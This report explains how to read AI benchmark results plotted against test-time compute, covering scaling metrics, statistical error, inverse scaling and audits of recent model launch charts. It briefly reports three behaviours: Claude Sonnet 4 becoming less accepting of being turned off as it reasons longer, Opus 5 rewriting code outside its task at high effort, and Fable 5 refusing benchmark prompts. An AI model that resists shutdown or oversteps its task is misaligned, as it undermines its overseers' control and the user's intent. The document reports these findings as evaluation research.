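A model can score higher because it solves new tasks, solves familiar tasks more often or finishes them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

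They fitted a statistical model to estimate how each measure changed from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. The token changes below are converted from the logarithms in their results.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Hacking challenges | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
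| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

On a scaling plot, better efficiency shifts the curve left, while better reach and reliability raise its right-hand end. The newer models improved in reach on all six benchmarks, in reliability on five, and in efficiency on four, with a large efficiency gain on the hacking challenges. Their gains therefore weren't limited to lower running costs.

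Newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens, and this could hide gains in efficiency. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. The results were similar on the five benchmarks with enough such tasks. The very large gains in reach and reliability on FrontierMath are the least trustworthy, because it had only four such tasks and newer models may have seen its public problems during training.

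The study also measured each curve's final score, its slope and the budget at which the model first passed 5%. The six models form 15 pairs of an older and a newer model. The reported rank correlations imply that on FrontierMath the newer model had the higher final score in 14 pairs, had the steeper slope in 12 and passed 5% at a smaller budget in 10. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 13, 8 and 11. Chance would give seven or eight, so the evidence that newer models have higher final scores is strong on both benchmarks. The evidence for steeper slopes depends on the benchmark, and the evidence for passing 5% at a smaller budget is weak on each benchmark taken separately.

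### When a small budget hides progress

If newer models differ from older ones mainly at the right-hand end of the curve, a test with a small budget will miss much of the difference. In the first table of this section, the model with the higher plateau is indistinguishable from the old one up to 100,000 tokens. An evaluator who stopped there would report no progress, although the new model can reach 80%.

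The FrontierMath results show a milder form of this pattern. The curves for the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earlier, while their successors generally kept improving at larger budgets. Epoch AI met the same problem in its own testing and raised its limit from 100,000 tokens to a million in November 2025, because models were increasingly running past the old one. A limit that rarely affected earlier models can hold back later ones, which makes progress over time look slower than it is.

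A small shared budget treats both models equally, but it can make the newer one seem hardly better than the model it replaces. The o3 results had the opposite problem. OpenAI's headline score came from a budget that its customers couldn't use, so people overestimated the model they would get. Matching the budgets fixes only the o3 problem. To avoid both, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models under the same rules over a wide range of budgets.

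Readers can rarely make such a comparison from published results. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported scores on the benchmarks in their study, and 42 gave no token limit.

Which part of the compute range to compare depends on the decision. A company that can use 10,000 tokens per customer question should compare the models at 10,000 tokens, because a higher plateau at 10 million is no use to it. A government assessing what a well-funded attacker could do with a model needs the results at 10 million, even if the two models look identical at 10,000.

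## Checking the ends of the curve and the error bars

Results at 10 million tokens are useful only if the right-hand end of the curve reflects the model's ability. The curve can flatten because the test stopped the model, keep rising because the scoring rule rules out a drop, or dip because two answers out of thirty changed from right to wrong by chance.

### Why a curve goes flat

A flat end is a true limit if the model had room to keep working and the extra work didn't help. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives a nearly flat example on 85 questions that require close attention to an image, for instance to count objects. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to its highest setting increased the cost per question nearly a hundredfold. Accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two questions to nine, and stayed far below human scores. The researchers conclude that the models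 failed to get the right information out of the image, not that they ran out of reasoning steps. These runs used only written reasoning, so the limit applies to that method, and a tool for enlarging parts of the image might still help.

A cap on tokens or turns (rounds of action by the model) can also make a curve go flat. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro stop a model after 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 turns use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns about 16 million. A curve from a 50-turn test would therefore go flat near half a million tokens, even for a model that could make good use of 10 million.

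With a timeout, extra reasoning can lower the score, because late answers count as wrong. *Late but Valuable* (2026) found that 99.8% of answers arrived within 10 seconds at low effort, but only 91.1% did at high effort. With a 10-second deadline, high effort would have to gain almost 9 points in accuracy to break even.

A model can also run out of context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. In one test of very long reasoning in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 12 of 30 responses overran the window. If responses that overrun give no answer, the score can't exceed 60%, however good the reasoning was.

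Finally, a curve may flatten because the model already answers most of the benchmark's questions correctly. Prucs and colleagues found that models levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOPs per question on the easier benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500, but kept improving at much higher compute on GPQA and the 2025 AIME.

| Cause of the flat end | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| True limit | Few runs reach any limit, and raising the limits doesn't help |
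| Token or turn cap | Many unsolved runs stop at the same count |
| Timeout | Many unsolved runs stop at the same time |
| Full context window | Long responses break off without an answer |
| Saturated benchmark | The score is close to the highest the answer key allows |

A rule that ends runs early can also flatten a curve. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues' rule against repeating an answer ended 94% of the no-feedback runs, and only 6% used up their tokens, so the token limit explains little of any flattening there. On TerminalBench, 34% of the no-feedback runs used up their tokens, so a higher limit is more likely to matter.

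### Measuring growth at the limit

McFadyen and colleagues measure whether a curve is still rising where the test ends. They compare the score at the token limit, or cap, with the score at half of it:

growth at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 61.2% with 10 million, its growth at the cap is 1.2 / 0.301, or about 4 points per tenfold increase. The researchers call the remaining growth weak if it is below 1 point per tenfold increase, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. A model that went from 60.0% to 60.2% over that doubling would have growth of about 0.7 and count as having plateaued.

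Very few runs can determine which side of this threshold a curve falls on. Each SWE-Bench Pro curve combines 500 runs (five on each of 100 tasks), so each run counts for 0.2 points. One run that first succeeds in the second half of the budget gives growth of 0.7, and two give 1.3. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, one such run gives growth of 5.5.

This may explain some puzzling results on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 was above it only with feedback. The researchers present the threshold as a descriptive convention rather than a statistical test.

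The measure also doesn't identify the cause of a plateau. On the simulated attack on a company network, scores levelled off for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to missing medical knowledge, the automated grader or the scaffold.

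### Curves that cannot fall

McFadyen and colleagues credit a run from the moment it first reaches its best score:

S(t) = s if t ≥ κ, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the best score the run reaches, κ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score, and t is the position on the compute axis. If a model submits the right answer at 200,000 tokens and replaces it with a wrong one at 400,000, the run still counts as a success at 10 million. The plotted curve averages these steps, so it can't fall. Coverage curves can't fall either, because another attempt can't undo an earlier success.

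Suppose 40 of 100 runs have the right answer at 100,000 tokens. By a million tokens, another 10 have found it, but 15 of the original 40 have changed to a wrong answer. The curve, which counts every run that has found the right answer at any point, rises from 40% to 50%, while the share of runs whose latest answer is right falls from 40% to 35%.

The researchers also rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission, which they consider closer to real use. Both rules lowered the success rate on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then made them worse. HealthBench's flat curve could hide a decline in the quality of the answers a user would receive. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the submissions could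 recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

### s1 and the value of "Wait"

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to reproduce o1's test-time scaling. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning to make s1-32B, then used budget forcing to shorten or extend its reasoning. Extending it by adding "Wait" raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 questions. The gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait".

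Most of the rise in s1's curve comes from the half of the method that cuts reasoning off. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested cutting off and extending separately. Wu set s1's maximum length from 500 to 8,000 tokens and used shorter limits for three other models. Accuracy rose with the limit for all four, including two models with no training on long chains of thought. Each model rarely reached its highest limit, so the rising curves show the harm done by interrupting a model, not a benefit from thinking for longer than it normally would.

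Extending the reasoning had little effect. With more than four "Waits", s1's score fluctuated because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. Wu also added "Wait" twice to the responses of four other models and averaged up to three runs of the 30 questions.

| Model | Original answer | After one "Wait" | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% |
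| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

Three models improved, by at most three correct answers out of 90. Between 70% and 99% of answers stayed the same after each "Wait", and some models generated text saying they would check their work, then repeated it.

Wu contrasts s1 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write longer chains during reinforcement learning as its accuracy rose. The contrast is useful, but the DeepSeek-R1-Zero plot follows a model through training, like the left panel of the o1 chart, so it doesn't show what happens when a finished model gets more compute. Wu's results show that cutting answers short can produce a curve like o1's, but not that o1's curve came from doing this.

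### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest task, the model must work out how many fruits you have, given an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or Python code.

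In the controlled set-up, the researchers varied length by asking for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural set-up, they collected five responses to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest and longest.

| Distracting material | Model | Set-up | Accuracy, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | Both | Nearly 100% to 85–90% |
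| Mathematics, five items | DeepSeek-R1 | Natural | 70% to 30% |
| Python code | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | Nearly 100% to about 80% |

OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the mathematics version, and in the controlled set-up it improved with more reasoning on the Python version.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Opus 4 first relied mainly on study hours, the best predictor, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. Showing it examples of students with their grades largely fixed this. On logic puzzles, Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all did worse on their longer responses in the natural set-up, while results in the controlled set-up were mixed.

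Longer reasoning can change a model's stated attitudes as well as its accuracy. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%, though trends on most other safety tests were flat or noisy.

In the natural set-up, confusion could cause both long reasoning and wrong answers, as a post on the forum LessWrong, *inverse scaling in test time compute 2*, points out. Comparing responses to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a model can still get confused on one attempt and not on another. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, by Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, found that correct solutions are often shorter than wrong ones to the same question, and confusion could explain that too.

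The objection is much weaker against the controlled set-up, where each point averages all the questions at one requested length. Opus 4's decline on the counting tasks appeared there, which is good evidence that asking for more reasoning made it perform worse. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30% appeared only in the natural set-up, so confusion may account for much of it.

Plots that pool different questions are even less reliable. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more on harder problems. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right using 2,000 tokens each, and 30% of hard ones right using 20,000. Accuracy plotted against length falls by 60 points, even if cutting the long responses short would make them less accurate.

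Two follow-up papers found similar declines. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), longer responses were less accurate on some benchmarks and more accurate on others. When the researchers added misleading material to the prompts, longer responses were less accurate for every model and benchmark. They used the natural set-up, so the confusion objection applies. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports that longer reasoning also reduced accuracy on questions with no determinate answer, but it tested general-purpose models rather than reasoning models.

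These declines are real for some models and tasks, but they aren't typical of benchmarks. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, and accuracy held up with longer reasoning on the standard arithmetic benchmarks they tried.

### The error on a 30-question test

If a model has an average success rate of p, the standard error of its score on n questions, with one attempt at each, is:

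standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error of a 50% score on 30 questions is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy from 32% to 68%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,500 questions.

Running the same test many times removes only part of this error. The full error has two sources: the luck of each attempt, and the luck of which questions are on the test. With m runs and a success chance of pᵢ on question i:

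variance of the score = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n × m) + variance of pᵢ / n

More runs shrink only the first term, while more questions shrink both. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of a large pool of questions and a 10% chance on the rest.

| Test | Standard error for these exact questions | Standard error for similar questions in general |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, 1 run | 5.5 points | 9.1 points |
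| 30 questions, 64 runs | 0.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 300 questions, 1 run | 1.7 points | 2.9 points |

An error bar based on 64 runs of one AIME can therefore be tiny and still be a poor guide to how the model would do on next year's exam. The right error bar depends on the claim. The first column applies to a claim about the 2024 AIME itself, and the second to a claim about competition mathematics.

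Hariri and colleagues add that the error estimate must match the method under test. A majority vote over 64 attempts gives one answer per question, so it counts as one run. To measure its run-to-run error, a researcher has to repeat the whole vote.

### When a difference or a slope means something

Two points on a curve normally use the same questions, which removes some of the error from their difference. The strength of the evidence depends on how many questions changed in each direction. If s1's gain on AIME came from two questions that changed from wrong to right and none that changed back, chance alone would produce that result a quarter of the time, just as two coin tosses both land heads a quarter of the time. Four gains and two losses would be even weaker evidence. With one run at each budget, the usual 5% standard requires at least six gains if there are no losses, which is a rise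 of 20 points on a 30-question test.

Small dips need the same scrutiny. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73% to 65% when its reasoning budget rose from about 128 tokens to 512. The test had 47 questions, so the drop amounts to fewer than four questions. Across the study, only 574 of 1,368 model calls gave valid responses, so the two scores may not cover the same questions.

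Larger tests can support firmer conclusions. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images. On 200 questions, raising the effort from low to high increased the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and reduced that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. If the questions are treated as independent, these changes are about 3.1 and 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. The paper also reports that Sol fell from 70% to 50% on one type of apparatus, but that result is based on only ten questions, so the drop is a difference of two questions.

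Even when a model solves more tasks overall with more compute, it may fail some that it solved with less. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found such losses between the lowest and highest effort settings for all eight models it tested on Terminal-Bench. Some of these losses would occur even if effort made no difference, because a model with a 50% chance of solving a task has a 25% chance of solving it in one run and failing it in the next.

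Choosing the highest point after seeing the results creates another error. If a model's true accuracy is the same at five budgets and each score comes from a separate run, the largest budget will have the highest score only about one time in five. The rest of the time, accuracy will seem to peak and then fall.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods* (2026) repeatedly interrupted six models' reasoning and sampled 16 answers at each interruption. Average accuracy ended 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak, depending on the model. With 16 answers per interruption, some of the peaks will be due to lucky samples, so the true losses are probably smaller.

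A slope fitted to several points is more reliable than the difference between two neighbouring points, provided the points cover a wide range. For the 30-question test in the table, with one separate run at each of five evenly spaced budgets across a hundredfold range, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in budget. A slope of 30, like the one Ord read off the o1 chart, would be easy to distinguish from zero, but a slope of 5 wouldn't. With only two budgets, one double the other, the standard error would be about 26 points per tenfold increase, which makes the slope almost meaningless.

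Those figures cover only the random variation between attempts. To include the variation from the choice of questions, a researcher can use a paired bootstrap, as Muennighoff and colleagues did for other comparisons on AIME. The researcher draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates the whole curve and its slope. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the slopes shows how much the result depends on particular questions.

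This check is necessary even when the curve is smooth. In a plot like McFadyen and colleagues', every point on a curve comes from the same runs, so the curve looks smooth even if there are only a few runs.

### How far to extend the line

There is no general rule for how far a fitted line can safely be extended, but about one doubling of compute beyond the last point is a reasonable limit for a forecast, and a tenfold extension is little better than a guess. In the five-budget example, the standard error of the fitted line is 4.2 points at the last budget, 5.1 points after one more doubling, and 7.3 points at ten times the last budget. These figures assume that the line stays straight, and the larger risk is that it bends. The next gains depend on how many questions need slightly more compute than anyone has tried, and the existing points contain little information about that.

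In the s1 results, accuracy rose as the token limit went from 500 to 8,000, but most of the gain came from letting the model finish. Once it could finish, forcing it to continue added only two correct answers. A reader who extended the earlier rise would have expected a much larger gain.

A curve that is still rising at the token cap may not keep rising beyond it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still above the 1-point threshold at 30 million tokens, with and without feedback. But McFadyen and colleagues expected both models' curves to flatten soon afterwards, judging by their shape.

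Even a one-doubling forecast should be made only when the score is well below 100%, few runs are hitting a limit, and the method stays the same. A line for single responses can't continue past the model's maximum response length.

A reader with the data can also fit a line to all but the last few points and see whether it predicts them. If its predictions are wrong for a doubling of compute that researchers have already tested, there is no reason to trust them for the next doubling. A better test is to run a random sample of the unsolved questions at the larger budget, which shows directly whether more compute solves any of them and doesn't require running the whole benchmark.

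## Auditing a current chart, and what a complete one reports

*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, which Anthropic published when it launched the model in July 2026, charts the model's scores at different effort settings. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives enough figures to calculate a slope for one of these charts. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 5, but the main results tables for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 give only one score per model on most benchmarks, so there is no curve to check.

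### Claude Opus 5 on FrontierBench

FrontierBench v0.1 has 74 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof. A model carries out each task by typing commands. Anthropic ran the tasks with a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent and averaged five attempts at each.

| Effort setting | Average score | Output tokens, relative to xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 36% |
| High | 39% | 81% |
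| Xhigh | 44.4% | 100% |
| Max | 43% | Not stated |

The chart's compute axis shows only effort labels, but readers can use the token figures in the system card to compare the levels by output tokens, assuming that Anthropic's "fewer output tokens" means fewer than at xhigh. On that reading, xhigh uses only 2.8 times as many output tokens as low.

Output-token counts omit most of what an agent processes, because the model rereads the growing record of its work before each new command. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model wrote 275 million tokens and read 28.3 billion on the company's Intelligence Index, or about 100 read for every one written. At list prices, input would make up about 95% of the token bill without discounts, and about a third if every input token qualified for the discount on text already processed. If FrontierBench runs are similar, the slope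 per dollar could differ a lot from the slope per output token.

The score is an average over single attempts, like pass@1. In 4% of the attempts, Opus 5's safety classifiers blocked some requests, and the older Opus 4.8 answered those instead. This could have changed the score by at most 4 points.

From low to xhigh effort, the score rises 19.4 points, a slope of 44 points per tenfold increase in output tokens, or 13 per doubling. The doubling figure is safer to quote because the data cover less than half of a tenfold interval. Extending the line by a full tenfold step would put Opus 5 at 88%, but at max effort, the only setting above xhigh, it scored no higher than at xhigh.

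The slope also appears to increase, from 40 points per tenfold increase between low and high to 59 between high and xhigh. Anthropic's written results give no margin of error, but the number of attempts limits the random variation. With 370 attempts per setting, the standard error of a 44% score on these exact tasks is at most 2.6 points. The standard error of the 5.4-point rise from high to xhigh could be as much as 3.6 points, which is too large to show that returns were increasing. The small drop at max is also within the noise, as Anthropic says. For a claim about similar tasks, the standard error of one score could be as large as 5.8 points.

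Anthropic's written results don't include a dollar cost per task, and relative token counts aren't enough to calculate one. But the launch post states that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score at a lower cost per task. The two models have the same token prices, so Opus 5 must have used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them. A higher score at a lower cost decides that comparison, even if the two curves don't overlap.

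The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear. With the same scaffold, Sol scored 37.5% at its best setting, max, which was 6.9 points behind Opus 5. The system card doesn't report how many tokens Sol used, so the gap could be larger or smaller at equal cost. In separate tests by the evaluator Harbor, where Sol used OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, Opus 5 led by 8.9 points. Sol scored about three points higher with the scaffold Anthropic chose than with Codex, so there is no sign that Anthropic's choice put Sol at a disadvantage.

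The written results also omit medium effort, any time or token limits, and the share of attempts that reached them. Without the limits and that share, a reader can't tell whether the curve flattens at max effort because more compute no longer helped Opus 5 or because attempts were cut off.

At most, the chart shows that on these 74 tasks, with this scaffold, Opus 5 scored about 19 points higher at xhigh effort than at low while using 2.8 times as many output tokens, and that max effort brought no detectable further gain.

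The chart doesn't support the claim that Opus 5 is more capable than Fable 5, which scored 33.7%. Fable 5's safety classifiers intervened in 26% of its attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over there too. Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% on its own. If it did equally well on the attempts it took over, Fable 5 scored about 39% on the rest, which would cut Opus 5's lead from 11 points to about 5. This correction is rough, because the blocked tasks may have been easier or harder than the others. But Anthropic also states that Opus 5 is not more capable than Fable 5 overall.

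The same problem affected other tests of Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts it refused, but much lower when evaluators counted refusals as failures. The first score is the one a customer needs if they will get the fallback answers, but neither score measures Fable 5's ability alone.

### Chartography's axes and error bars

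*Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) plots scores against both dollars and generated tokens per attempt. Its benchmark, from the data company Surge AI, has 100 questions about charts that professionals use, such as survival curves and wind maps. The paper reports pass@1 for 30 configurations of 18 models, with 20 attempts per question.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the two highest scores, 39.5% at its default setting and 45.0% at maximum effort. Garre and colleagues say that going from roughly 40% to 45% multiplies the cost "several-fold". If that means three to five times, the slope is 8 to 12 points per tenfold increase in cost. The dashed line along the top of their plot joins the best scores at each cost, regardless of model, so it doesn't give a slope for any one model.

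The scores behind the plot have 95% intervals, such as ±1.1 points for Sol's 45.0%. This interval is too narrow to include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Even if all 100 questions were equally hard, 2,000 attempts at a 45% success rate would give an interval of ±2.2 points, and differences in difficulty would widen it. The published interval must therefore cover only the variation between attempts at the same questions. For similar questions in general, the interval calculated from the published one would be about ±8.5 points.

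The published interval is still enough to show that Sol's 5.5-point gain on these charts was real.

Of the 12 models tested at two effort settings, 11 scored higher at the higher setting, and the median gain across all 12 was 4.5 points. Garre and colleagues read the responses and found that when a model misread a chart, longer reasoning often built on the mistake instead of correcting it. Newer models passed July's models within four months, so the small gains from extra effort in July did not show that AI was close to a limit on reading charts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, lists scores of 73.4% for Fable 5.2, 72.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

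### Labelling since September 2024

The compute axes of OpenAI's o1 chart had no numbers. Since then, developers have become much better at describing how they ran a test, but they still often leave out how much compute it used.

The Opus 5 launch is a clear improvement. A footnote to its FrontierBench chart lists the scaffold, the number of attempts and the fallback model. For DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, Anthropic plots score against average cost per task at each effort level. Anthropic also discloses complications that the scores don't show. On the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, one of Opus 5's 24 solutions came from a second try at lower effort, after the first had used up its 256,000 output tokens.

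Anthropic also explains why Opus 5's curve on FrontierCode, a test of software changes, peaks at medium effort and then falls. The benchmark penalises unnecessary edits, and at higher effort Opus 5 tended to improve code that it hadn't been asked to touch. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes a task in which the model changed one character at low effort, but at xhigh also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code. Anthropic found that telling the model to stay within the task recovered most of the loss, but it reported scores from runs without that instruction.

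OpenAI's September launch post for GPT-6 Astra is more mixed. Its tables show OpenAI's highest score "at any effort" without naming the setting that produced it, so Astra's scores on different rows may come from different settings. Taking the maximum also favours lucky results. If five settings were equally good and each had a separate run, the highest score would on average be about 1.2 standard errors too high. On a test the size of FrontierBench, that could be as much as 3 points.

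The post does label some scores well. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled software, it gives Astra 88.0% for a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Its footnotes also show that some comparisons aren't matched. On the extended version of FrontierCode, Astra leads Opus 5 by 64.5% to 63.6%, but OpenAI had told Astra to avoid "unrelated cleanup". A similar instruction helped Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic's official score for Opus 5 came without one. OpenAI says it didn't optimise the prompt for the benchmark, but the instruction could easily account for a lead of 0.9 points.

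Anthropic's November table for Fable 5.2 uses each model's highest available effort and marks exceptions, such as xhigh for Fable 5.2 on a new version of FrontierCode. Its scores are therefore easier to place on a curve than OpenAI's, which use an unnamed maximum. But the table doesn't give tokens or cost per task, so readers must get those from an outside tester such as Artificial Analysis.

### What recent guidance asks for

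Hariri and colleagues ask researchers to evaluate the whole inference system. They want researchers to name the exact model version, the prompt, the method of choosing tokens, the software that controls the search or picks an answer, any verifier or judge, the budget and the stopping rule, and to report scores, costs and uncertainty together.

They also separate two kinds of comparison. Researchers can apply several selection rules to the same stored responses to see which rule chooses best, or run each complete system from the start to also measure how much compute it uses. The difference matters for methods that stop early. A rule that stops generation after 10 responses saves compute, but picking an answer from the first 10 of 64 stored responses does not, because the system has already generated all 64.

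McFadyen and colleagues ask for an explicit protocol, scores over a range of budgets and comparisons at matched budgets. They want the low end of the curve as well as the high end, because it shows what someone with little money could do with a model.

They also had to convert other evaluators' turn and time limits into tokens. Developers could spare readers this conversion by reporting tokens alongside those limits.

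Verma recommends publishing with every score the length limit, the actual distribution of response lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit, and the stopping conditions. With this information, a reader could see that Qwen3-8B scored only 0.08% on school mathematics in one test because an eight-token limit had cut off every response.

The list should also include the software that runs the model. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only this software moved one model's score on the same benchmark by up to 16.6 points.

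The table combines these recommendations with the problems found in the two audits.

| Item | Why it matters | What to conclude if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and numbers on the compute axis | They determine the slope and range | Read only the direction and rough shape |
| Compute actually used, including input, discarded attempts and scoring | Settings and limits don't measure use | Don't infer the cost of a score |
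| Scoring rule | One attempt, a vote and coverage can differ widely | Don't assume a user would get this score from one try |
| Model version, prompt, scaffold and software | Each can change the score | Credit the result to the whole system, and don't compare small differences |
| Refusals and fallback models | Another model may have done some of the work | Don't treat the score as one model's ability |
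| Limits, stopping rules and the share of runs they ended | They can make a curve go flat | Don't read a flat end as the model's limit |
| Several budgets shared by all models | A lead at one budget may vanish at another | Limit the comparison to the points shown |
| Number of questions and runs, with error bars | Small tests produce chance differences | Estimate the error from the number of questions, or ignore small gaps |

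As with the o1 chart's blank axis, a missing item isn't evidence that the developer is hiding a bad result.

### Expense, secrecy and cheaper disclosures

Measuring a full curve can be expensive. Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.2 at max effort costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per Intelligence Index task. If a FrontierBench attempt cost the same, five attempts at each of 74 tasks would cost about $9,800. Testing all five effort settings would cost less than $49,000 because lower settings use fewer tokens. That is a small sum for Anthropic but a large one for a university group, especially one comparing six models.

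Long agent runs cost even more. McFadyen and colleagues allowed each model up to 30 billion tokens on SWE-Bench Pro alone (100 tasks, ten runs per task and 30 million tokens per run). The tokens beyond the usual limit raised scores by an average of just 0.3 points. A developer could reasonably object to paying for such a small gain, but only testing could confirm that the curve was nearly flat there.

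Cheaper tests can provide most of the information. If the software records how many tokens a model has used when it first submits a correct answer, one set of runs with a limit of 10 million tokens also gives the score at every lower limit. Different effort settings still need separate tests, because a model asked to be brief may work differently from one that is cut off. For those tests, a developer could run the full benchmark at two or three settings and only a random sample of the tasks at the most expensive one, with a wider error bar to reflect the smaller sample.

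Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold token counts before a model goes on sale than afterwards. Once it is on sale, customers can see token counts on their bills, and outside testers publish them. Artificial Analysis (2026) broke down Fable 5.1's benchmark results across all its effort settings. Withholding average token counts for a model on sale therefore hides little from rivals. For an unreleased model, a developer could publish relative figures like those in the Opus 5 system card.

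Developers who think customers want one number from a launch post can keep that number and add the effort setting, the average cost per task and the number of attempts next to it.

The most useful easy disclosure would be a file with one row per attempt, listing the task ID, setting, tokens used, cost, score and reason the attempt ended. Most evaluation software already records this, and the IDs wouldn't reveal the text of private questions. With such a file for Opus 5, outsiders could calculate the missing cost per task and error bars, and check whether a limit had stopped it at max effort.
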